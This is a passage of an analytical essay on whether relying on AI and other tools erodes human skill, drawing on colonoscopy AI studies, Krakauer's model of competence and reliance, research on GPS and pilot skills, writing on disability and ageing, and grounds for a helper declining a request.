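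*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes further mixed results. In a 2024 study, Karny and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance while they had it, with no detectable loss or gain in skill afterwards. In another study, people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks.

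The decline in the second study could mean that people had stopped examining claims carefully, or that they were getting bored. Either way, repeated use did not make them better at checking facts.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Trained professionals are the best people to study for deskilling, because they already have a skill to lose. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some colonoscopy equipment includes AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

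*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some dates but not others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. In roughly the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%).

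The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. If their ability really fell this much, the consequences could be serious, because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

But the study was observational, and the use of AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland temporarily suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

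The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall in detection after adjusting for age, sex and reason for referral, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission because rushed inspections could explain much of the fall.

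Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. If the patients were similar and the AI was useful, the rate should have gone up. Perhaps the doctors were searching so much less carefully that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps something unrelated to AI, such as a change in patients or a heavier workload, had lowered detection in all examinations.

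Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

Two other measures in the study did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per examination still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, much like the main measure. That drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, which is reassuring for patients, but these may also be the growths an inattentive doctor is least likely to miss.

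The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be chance. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if some of those earlier rates had been unusually high by luck. A general effect of AI on doctors' attention should have been more widespread, but the subgroups are too small to be sure.

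### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths for them. Doctors who are used to waiting for AI to mark growths may keep waiting even when it is off.

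That would be closer to reduced persistence than to deskilling, and it might pass quickly once the AI was permanently removed. It would still matter to patients seen before it passed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, professionals practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. For instance, a doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths could spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They don't consider this harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish records can't show whether the doctors improved at anything else, so reallocation is only a possibility.

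Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. That is a fair description of what the study achieved, and it is more cautious than much of the discussion about it.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Two longer studies did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers paired similar patients from the two kinds of room, leaving 4,712 patients for analysis. The examinations involved 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

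The researchers tracked detection with a running total, known as a cumulative sum. In its simplest form it is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - p)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma in examination $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the expected detection rate. If $p$ is 0.25, each success adds 0.75 and each examination without a find subtracts 0.25. The line rises while a doctor is beating 25% and falls if performance slips, so a gradual loss of skill should show up as a downward bend.

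No such decline appeared in the examinations without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced improved further, while those below 25% stayed about the same.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. The evidence is weaker than that, because the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors often improve over three years anyway, so AI could have slowed their progress without reversing it. The editorial acknowledges that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

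The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. This can't explain why the two studies' results differ, because every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry about the Japanese results. Doctors found more invasive cancers and other advanced growths in the rooms without AI, and Henry and East suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributes the difference to small samples and unmeasured differences between patients. This dispute is about what doctors miss while using AI, so it provides little evidence about their ability without it.

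The Norwegian study is the closest to a true withdrawal test among doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

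| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' rate was still higher than at the start, at 36.3%, but they were seeing older patients by then, and the gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

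The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their detection rate was 28.3% before AI and plausibly between about 23% and 31% afterwards, so they could have lost up to about five percentage points, but the results don't suggest a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. Changes over time could again have affected the results, because everyone went through the phases in the same order and some doctors may have been improving anyway. Another limitation is that three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

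Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results of both studies could be correct if AI makes doctors less vigilant only while it is part of their routine. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups. To test the explanation, researchers would need to follow the same doctors on AI-free days during a period of AI use, and then for several months without AI.

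For new doctors, the concern is that using AI during training could keep them from learning skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it, once they were working independently. It reported that training with AI improved the quality of their colonoscopies. This is encouraging, but the study used past records and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

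The evidence for deskilling in medicine is very limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one.

### How long the losses last

Most of the clear losses appeared soon after people had used AI, while the studies that lasted longest mostly found none.

| Study | Result without help | Most likely kind of loss | When measured |
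|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Worse | Reduced persistence and missed learning | Immediately after removal |
| Bastani and colleagues | Worse with GPT Base, unchanged with GPT Tutor | Missed learning | Soon after practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | Worse | Missed learning | Soon after the task |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | No significant change | None found | After the learning session |
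| Kestin and colleagues | Better than after a class | None | After the lesson |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Worse | Reduced vigilance or deskilling, if AI was the cause | On AI-free days in the first three months or so |
| Okumura and colleagues | No decline | None found | In AI-free examinations over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No significant change | None found | In the months after removal |

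The short studies mostly involved learners and the long ones involved trained doctors, so the difference in results could be due to the people as much as the time. It therefore doesn't show that the losses wear off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects they found would last even a few hours. People's persistence might well recover after a night's sleep. Missed learning is less likely to recover by itself, because a pupil who never worked through a topic won't learn it by waiting, although a few hours of practice might be enough to catch up.

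The colonoscopy results may also be a poor guide to the effects of chat assistants. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and removes any polyps. In Poland and Japan, doctors also did many examinations without AI. Doctors therefore kept practising nearly all of their skills. A programmer who has an assistant write all of her code gets much less practice, and we can't infer from the studies of doctors how well she would write it herself after three years.

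## Why might dependence last after the help is reduced?

A programmer who suspects that her skills are slipping can use her AI assistant less, but even with time she might not become as able as a colleague who had always used it that little. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute makes this argument in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), using a mathematical model in which competence and reliance affect each other. In the model, two people with equal access to the same tool can settle into opposite states, one competent and one dependent, and stay there. Which state each person reaches depends on whether they learned the skill before they had the tool.

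### Practice and loss

The first equation describes competence, $c$, which is unassisted performance on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = r(1-x)(T-c) - m\,x\,c$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which competence changes. Reliance, $x$, is the share of a task's steps that the person hands to the tool. The first term on the right is learning, which happens only on the steps she does herself, $1-x$. The parameter $r$ sets its speed, and it slows as she approaches a ceiling, $T$. The second term is loss, which happens on the steps she hands over. The parameter $m$ sets its speed, and she loses more when she has more skill.

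The ceiling $T$ is the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that a user can rebuild in her head. Krakauer puts it near 1 for a map or an abacus and much lower for satellite navigation, which hides the calculation that turns positions into a route.

Suppose reliance never changes. Competence then settles where learning and loss cancel out:

$$c = \frac{r(1-x)\,T}{r(1-x) + m\,x}$$

If learning and loss are equally fast ($r = m$) and the tool is fully transparent ($T = 1$), someone who hands over half the steps settles at 0.5, and someone who hands over 90% settles at 0.1. With a less transparent tool ($T = 0.3$), someone who hands over half the steps settles at 0.15.

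Nothing in this calculation makes dependence last. With the transparent tool, a person who cut her reliance from 90% to 50% would climb from 0.1 to 0.5, however long she had relied on it. But people who can't do a task well are more tempted to hand it over, so the people who most need to cut back will find it hardest to do so.

### Two stable states

The second equation describes how reliance responds:

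$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta\,a\,s(c)\,(1-x) - \big(\alpha(1-a) + \varepsilon\big)\,x, \qquad s(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c_0 - c)}}$$

Here $a$ is the tool's availability, from 0 (never at hand) to 1 (always at hand), and $s(c)$ is the temptation to use it at competence $c$. Temptation is close to 1 when competence is well below a threshold $c_0$ and close to 0 when it is well above. The slope $k$ sets how sharply temptation falls as competence rises past $c_0$.

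The first term makes reliance grow, and the growth is faster when the tool is more available and more tempting. The constant $\beta$ sets the overall speed, and the factor $1-x$ slows the growth as fewer steps remain to hand over. The second term makes reliance shrink. People give up a tool when they can't get it, at a speed set by $\alpha$, and they also gradually stop using it at a small constant rate, $\varepsilon$.

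Krakauer chose the values $r = 1$, $m = 1.2$, $\beta = 3$, $\alpha = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $c_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 12$. With these values, a fully transparent tool and availability at 0.6, competence and reliance both stop changing at three points. He gives the competence figures below, and the reliance figures follow from his equations.

| Point | Competence | Steps handed over | After a small disturbance |
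|---|---|---|---|
| Competent state | 0.99 | 1% | Returns |
| Tipping point | 0.67 | 29% | Moves away |
| Dependent state | 0.19 | 78% | Returns |

A programmer in the competent state writes nearly all her own code, which keeps her in practice, so she has little reason to ask for help. In the dependent state, she hands over most of the work because she does it badly, and so gets too little practice to improve. A competent programmer recovers on her own from a short lapse. But if a lapse takes her past the tipping point, she keeps getting worse until she reaches the dependent state, even though the tool is no more available than before.

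Now suppose that availability rises slowly, so that a well-trained user has time to settle at each level, and then falls again. Krakauer's equations give these results:

| Availability | Competence on the way up | Competence on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When availability rises above about 0.87, the competent state disappears and the user's competence collapses. Lowering availability to 0.6 doesn't restore it, because her competence is by then so low that she hands over most of the steps and gets too little practice to improve. She recovers only when availability falls below about 0.38, where the dependent state disappears. This kind of lag, in which the present state depends on past states, is called hysteresis.

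The collapse comes with little warning. At an availability of 0.86, the user's competence is still about 0.93, and the user hands over only about 5% of the steps.

The same two thresholds apply to different learners in Krakauer's model. A well-trained person keeps her competence until availability reaches about 0.87, while someone who never learned the task fails to acquire it once availability exceeds about 0.38. In the model, this missed learning leads to the same state as deskilling. In Krakauer's example, an adult who learned arithmetic before she had a calculator can still do sums by hand decades later, while a child who gets the calculator first may never learn.

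### The choice of numbers

The thresholds depend on parameters that Krakauer chose, and nobody has measured them in people. If the rate of loss were 0.6 instead of 1.2, the thresholds would move from 0.38 and 0.87 to about 0.56 and 0.97. It is also not obvious how to measure a real assistant's availability. Even if a chatbot on every phone has an availability of 1, a school that bans it during lessons lowers that number, and the model gives no way to calculate by how much.

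Whether there are two stable states also depends on the parameters. With Krakauer's slope of 12, temptation rises from 23% to 77% of its maximum as competence falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With a slope of 6, which seems just as plausible, it would rise from 35% to 65%. With that change alone, the equations have only one resting point at each level of availability, and competence recovers along the same path by which it fell. Krakauer finds that the two states also disappear if the skill is demanding enough to acquire and maintain. Competence then declines smoothly as availability rises, and prior learning offers no lasting protection.

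Krakauer's claim that a sufficiently opaque tool erodes competence "however skilled the user" has a more basic problem, because his first equation predicts this loss even if the tool is never used. For example, an expert navigator with a competence of 0.9 might own a satellite navigation device, to which Krakauer assigns a transparency of 0.25, and never switch it on. Her reliance is 0, but the learning term is negative because her competence is above the ceiling of 0.25, so the equation predicts that practising will reduce her competence until it reaches that ceiling.

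Krakauer avoids this case by restricting the model to people who always work with tools. In his simulations of opaque tools, nobody starts with more competence than the tool's transparency allows, so the expert has lost most of her skill before the simulation begins. Krakauer therefore assumes the conclusion that expertise can't protect her.

This matters for AI because Krakauer predicts a collapse of competence partly on the grounds that AI is opaque. His classification of tools, however, puts a language model's effective transparency at about 0.75, not far below a map's, when users reconstruct and check its answers, and at almost zero when they accept its answers uncritically. He estimated these values because he had no data from which to calculate them. The difference between the two uses makes sense, but we can't use the numbers to predict whether competence will collapse.

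### Skill decay with disuse

Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of his model and finds the strongest support for the claim that skills fade without practice. He relies on a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. He fits a curve to these results that levels off over time, with cognitive skills reaching half of their eventual loss in about 48 days and physical skills in about 106.

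A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. These figures aren't directly comparable with Krakauer's, because Krakauer's concern half of the eventual loss, not half of the gain. But they confirm that people can lose a great deal of skill within a year of disuse.

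Skill loss is often partial. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their improvement in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found a moderate average loss across 111 results, with no clear linear relationship to the length of disuse. In Krakauer's first equation, by contrast, the skill of someone who hands over every step falls steadily towards zero.

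People who use a tool may also still be practising the skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks, so attentive supervision may preserve some skill. This fits Krakauer's view, because he counts checking and reconstructing a tool's output as the user's own work.

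Haslbeck and Hörmann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. This supports the first equation, in which competence depends on continuing to do the work. It supports the second less, because pilots don't freely choose how much they rely on automation. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, and a decline in their skills doesn't change their schedules.

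### Satellite navigation and maps

Krakauer calls the evidence for his claim about transparency strong, but the research on navigation doesn't justify that rating. His main source is Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), which tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on several measures of spatial memory, with correlations of about −0.2. Among the 13 drivers who returned three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, including how well they drew a map of the maze ($r = -0.52$).

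Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes on a later test. The ratings therefore can't rule out that weaker navigators used GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot also caution against strong conclusions because the follow-up included only 13 people.

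In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that GPS use had a small association with poorer knowledge of the surroundings ($r = -0.18$) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction ($r = -0.25$). They judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, and they think causation may run both ways.

Experiments that assigned people to use GPS give mixed results. Of six that measured what people learned about their surroundings, two found that GPS users learned less, two found no difference and two found some advantage for GPS users. One of the last two let people keep the GPS during the test, and the other found an advantage on only one measure. Comparisons with maps bear most directly on transparency, but their results are also mixed. One experiment found that GPS users learned the layout less well than map users, while another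 found no difference in how well the two groups judged directions.

Most of these experiments also measured whether people had learned a particular route or area, not whether they had lost a general ability to navigate. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing that loss in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, which followed 33 people, 17 of whom used GPS glasses, for three months. According to Miola and colleagues, the glasses had no significant effect on how well people found their way, though participants wore them for only about three hours a week.

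Older drivers are a useful test of the claim that opaque tools erode even established skill, because many learned to find their way long before satellite navigation. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 people with an average age of 71 and nearly 50 years of driving experience. More frequent GPS users rated their orientation as worse, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, because most GPS users in the study used it rarely or only on some journeys.

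The gap between what these drivers believed and what they could do suggests another reason dependence might last. In Krakauer's second equation, temptation depends on actual competence. But *How is GPS used?* describes research in which people who felt dependent on GPS were more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. Someone who has lost no skill may stay dependent because she wrongly believes she would get lost without GPS, never switches it off, and so never finds out that she would have managed.

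### A test of the tipping point

Krakauer accepts that the evidence for two stable states is indirect. It comes from aviation, where researchers have described a vicious circle in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation. One of his sources, Casner and colleagues' study, tested each pilot only once, so it could not show whether a pilot had settled into a stable state. Krakauer also notes that no study has measured competence, reliance and the effect of prior learning together.

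He proposes raising a tool's availability and then lowering it again for the same people. The experiment might go like this:

1. Train people in a skill that they can afford to lose, such as finding their way around a virtual town.
2. Let them use a navigation aid on 20% of trips, then 40%, and so on, leaving them free to ignore it.
3. At each level, wait until their performance stops changing, and test them without the aid.
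4. Reduce the aid through the same levels, with the same tests.

If there is no tipping point, people should do equally well at 60% whether help is increasing or decreasing. If Krakauer is right, some should do much worse when help is decreasing, and stay that way. The waiting matters because someone slowly relearning the town would also score lower for a while. Because skills fade gradually, the experiment could take more than a year.

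Repeated testing is a problem because every test without the aid gives people practice. The researchers would also need a comparison group that kept the same level of aid throughout, since people might improve with experience or get bored.

Existing studies can't replace this experiment. The Norwegian doctors whose detection rates hardly changed after they stopped using AI went straight from having it to having none, and Krakauer's model also predicts recovery in that case. The nursing-home programmes may have had weak results because staff reduced their help too little to pass the lower threshold, but illness and lost muscle would also explain those results.

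Recovery may also be easier than the model implies, because the model uses a single number, $c$, both for a skill that a person has lost and for one that she still has but can't readily use. Krakauer mentions this distinction and suggests that the second kind of skill can return if the tool goes away early enough. Many of the nursing-home residents seem to have had skills of this second kind.

### Helpers that respond to the user

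In Krakauer's general model of tools, a tool's availability and transparency stay the same whatever happens to the user. A map doesn't become more detailed because its owner gets worse at reading it. Human helpers do respond to changes in the person they help, as when an aide takes over more tasks from a resident who has slowed down. An AI assistant could also respond within a conversation, by explaining more or less, and approval training could change the assistant over successive versions.

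How the helper responds to dependence could determine whether it lasts. At an availability of 0.6, Krakauer's dependent user is stuck at a competence of 0.19. A helper that noticed this and cut its availability below 0.38 would give her enough practice to recover, but one that stepped in more often would lower her competence further.

Cutting back on help for the weakest users is risky because real beginners often get stuck, as many of those without help apparently did in the trial of ChatGPT's worked solutions. The equations leave out this risk. In the first equation, a complete beginner working alone learns faster than anyone else, because she is furthest from the ceiling. Before cutting back, a helper would have to judge whether a struggling user needs more room to practise or an explanation of how to begin.

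## When is dependence acceptable, and who should decide?

Before helping less, an assistant should also consider whether the person minds being dependent. People don't mind depending on others for most things. Someone who drives to work relies on a mechanic and would gain little by learning to repair a gearbox, because learning would take time from other things. If a programmer is glad to have an assistant write her tests, the fact that she would now write worse tests alone is a weak objection.

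Sharma and colleagues similarly say in *Who's in Charge?* that a person who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over her life. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. They don't object to deference itself either, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else.

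### Dependence that serves a goal

Margret Baltes, whose observers had documented the dependency-support script, came to think that dependence could be part of ageing well. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, define success as reaching one's own goals, whatever they are. They describe three ways in which people manage this as their strength and health decline:

- Selection is concentrating on fewer activities or goals, usually the ones that matter most.
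- Compensation is reaching the same goal by a different route when the old one no longer works.
- Optimisation is building up the abilities and resources needed for the chosen goals.

An ageing marathon runner who still wants to win might enter fewer and easier races against people her own age (selection), warm up longer (compensation) and improve her diet (optimisation). Delegation is a form of compensation. For example, someone who can no longer stand at a stove can hire a cook and keep hosting dinners.

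Baltes and Carstensen also describe a person who asks for help walking to the music room. If her main goal is to keep playing the piano, the request is sensible, because she arrives with energy to play. If she wants to keep her legs strong, accepting help undermines that goal. An observer recording morning care would have classified the request as dependent behaviour in either case.

In *Dependency*, the philosopher Eva Kittay describes a 1995 article in which Baltes distinguished learned dependency from learned helplessness. People learn helplessness when nothing they do has a predictable effect, so they stop trying. They learn dependency when acting dependent predictably brings somebody to them. Some of the older people Baltes studied also accepted help with tasks they could have managed with great effort, and saved their energy for things they enjoyed more.

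Saving energy is a better defence of dependence than gaining company. Residents gained company by needing help because they got so little response when they managed alone, so they were making the best of a bad arrangement. An aide who stayed to chat while a resident did up her own buttons would have given her both company and practice. But Kittay gives no figure for how many people put the energy they saved to better use, and Baltes and Carstensen acknowledged that almost no research had examined how the three processes work together.

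### Independence and interdependence

Many disability activists reject doing things alone as the measure of a good life. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, wrote that "independence does not mean doing things physically alone" (quoted in Kittay, 2011, *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*). For Heumann, it meant making one's own decisions. By this definition, a woman who tells an assistant how to dress her is as independent as one who dresses herself.

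Kittay thinks even this gives independence too much importance. Her daughter Sesha, then aged 40, could not speak, read or walk without help, and no training would have made her self-supporting. She loved music, good food and other people. Heumann's definition doesn't help Sesha much, because some impairments also limit the decisions a person can make. Kittay argues that everyone depends on others at some stage of life, and that dependence can bring trust and closeness as well as frustration.

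Researchers who design technology for disabled people have taken up the idea under the name of interdependence. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, Bennett, Brady and Branham emphasise what disabled people contribute when they work out access with others. They offer interdependence as a complement to independence, "not a prescription", so they leave open which to favour in a given case.

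*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analyses 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and finds that they often equate autonomy with independence. But a person can choose to be helped, and can also be left to cope alone against her will. The paper therefore proposes asking "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?". It uses the word dependence only for arrangements whose terms someone else imposes, whether or not the person has help.

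| | The resident sets the terms | Someone else sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task alone | She dresses herself because she likes to | Staff refuse to dress her, to keep her in practice |
| She has help | She asks an aide to dress her and saves her strength for the piano | An aide takes the hairbrush out of her hand |

Jang and colleagues chose papers for their rich detail, so their analysis doesn't show how many disabled people would rather have help than manage alone. But it does show why a general aim such as preserving autonomy needs more explanation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) says that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and "not rest upon unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". But a person may exercise her autonomy by choosing material dependence, as the pianist does.

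These arguments support reliance on AI only up to a point. Depending on a chatbot doesn't take up a human carer's time, which makes it easier to defend than some dependence on people. But the trust and closeness that Kittay values come from a relationship in which both sides matter to each other, and a coding assistant offers little of that. The company that runs the assistant can also raise its price or withdraw it. A user who can't work without it has to accept the company's terms, so reliance she chose freely can become dependence in Jang and colleagues' sense.

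### Skills that are risky to give up

People need some skills to check the help they get. Relying on GPS seems harmless partly because we assume that GPS is right. If a ship's receiver gives a false position and nobody aboard has another way to find it, the crew will be wrong about where they are. Navigating by the stars would then meet Sharma and colleagues' own test, because the crew needs it to see their situation accurately. Programmers need debugging in the same way, to check code that AI writes, and debugging is the skill on which developers who had used AI fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A programmer can safely forget how to write a sorting function if she, a colleague or a good set of tests would still catch a bad one.

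Some skills are needed to learn others. An adult who no longer studies mathematics loses little by having an assistant do her fractions, but a pupil who does the same will struggle with algebra the following year. Neither the pupil nor the assistant can see that from the homework. Children usually have more left to learn that builds on a given skill, which is one reason to treat their delegation differently from an adult's.

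People also need some skills to act on their own values. Someone who has an assistant write every difficult message to her sister may eventually be unable to say what she means without it. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* regretted messages that they felt weren't really theirs. Individual differences matter most for these skills. Cooking, for example, can be a chore to one person but the way another looks after her family.

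Even a sensible person may delegate too much if she doesn't see the loss coming. The Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot overestimated what they had learned, and in Krakauer's model a user's competence stays high until shortly before it collapses. Baltes's older people could judge better what to delegate, because they had dressed themselves for seventy years and knew both how hard it was and what they were giving up. A student who has never written a program by herself can't weigh the effort against the loss in the same way.

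The theory of selection and compensation doesn't support early delegation either. Baltes and Carstensen say it is of the utmost importance to build up abilities and resources in early and middle life, partly because people draw on them later. An 80-year-old pianist is deciding how to use abilities that a 15-year-old is still building.

But being a novice at a task is different from being a child. A 45-year-old accountant may know nothing about programming and still be the best judge of whether to learn it. She may not know how the help will affect her, but a helper can tell her that without making the decision for her. Experts vary too, and according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), whether reflective ways of using AI sustain expertise depends on who uses them and whether their organisations support them.

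### Four grounds for refusing a request

Christian notes that good carers sometimes say no, and asks what could justify refusing. A system that simply learned a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. Christian lists four possible grounds for refusal but does not choose among them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a finished script that combines three spreadsheets into a monthly report. She has never said whether she wants to learn programming, and the assistant knows nothing else about her.

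The carer may have its own aims. A parent stops a child from pushing metal into an electrical socket because the parent doesn't want the child electrocuted, whatever the child wants. Christian sees something similar when assistants refuse to help with bombs or fraud, since those refusals reflect other people's preferences. But helping a user with a spreadsheet script harms nobody. The developer might want her to become a better programmer, but it would then be using her request to pursue its own project. Developers also want revenue, and a rule that let their aims override hers could equally justify keeping her dependent.

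Perhaps the assistant should serve the user's future self. An adult may be grateful that her parents limited her sweets and screen time. Similarly, the user with the spreadsheets might wish in a year that she had learned to write the script, for example if she is a student with an exam. If she manages an office and never needs another script, she will be glad that she finished the report and went home. The assistant doesn't know which future she will have, and its choice may also shape what she comes to value. If it pushes her to learn programming, she may end up enjoying it and be grateful for the push. If it gives her the script, she may be just as pleased with how she spent the time. Since she could approve of either choice afterward, predicted gratitude can't settle which one the assistant should make.

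A third possibility is that her goals conflict. She may want the report by five o'clock and also want to rely less on other people's code. Christian suggests that carers may try to serve a person's "higher" purposes in such cases. The gambler has often shown that he is conflicted by trying to stop, but this user has given no such evidence. Even if she wants to learn, she may reasonably put the deadline first today and practise at the weekend.

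The last ground is an objective idea of welfare, under which the carer does what is good for a person even if that person doesn't want it. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking are separate systems in the brain, so people can be strongly drawn to things they don't enjoy. This is a good reason to doubt that clicks measure welfare, but it doesn't show that programming is good for everyone. The objective ground is more convincing for abilities that almost any life requires, such as reading, and for people who are still acquiring them.

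None of the four justifies refusing this user. At most they give the assistant a reason to find out more. A rough calculation shows how sure it would need to be before holding back. Let $q$ be the chance that she wants to learn, $L$ the cost to a learner of being handed the answer, and $D$ the cost to everyone else of being given hints when they wanted the script. Hints are the better choice only if

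$$qL > (1-q)D, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

If the lost practice is as bad as the delay, the assistant should hold back only if she is more likely than not to want to learn. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

Asking her may be better than guessing. Suppose that $L$ and $D$ are both 1, that the burden of answering a question counts as a loss of 0.1, and that there is a 30% chance she wants to learn. The expected loss is then 0.3 for giving the script, 0.7 for giving hints and 0.1 for asking. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss from giving her the script is 0.05, and the question isn't worth the interruption. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that hints would work for a learner, though a real beginner might get stuck. The formula also treats the request as a single event. By the fortieth similar request, the lost practice has added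 up, and one question could settle how to handle many more.

### When withholding help is overprotective

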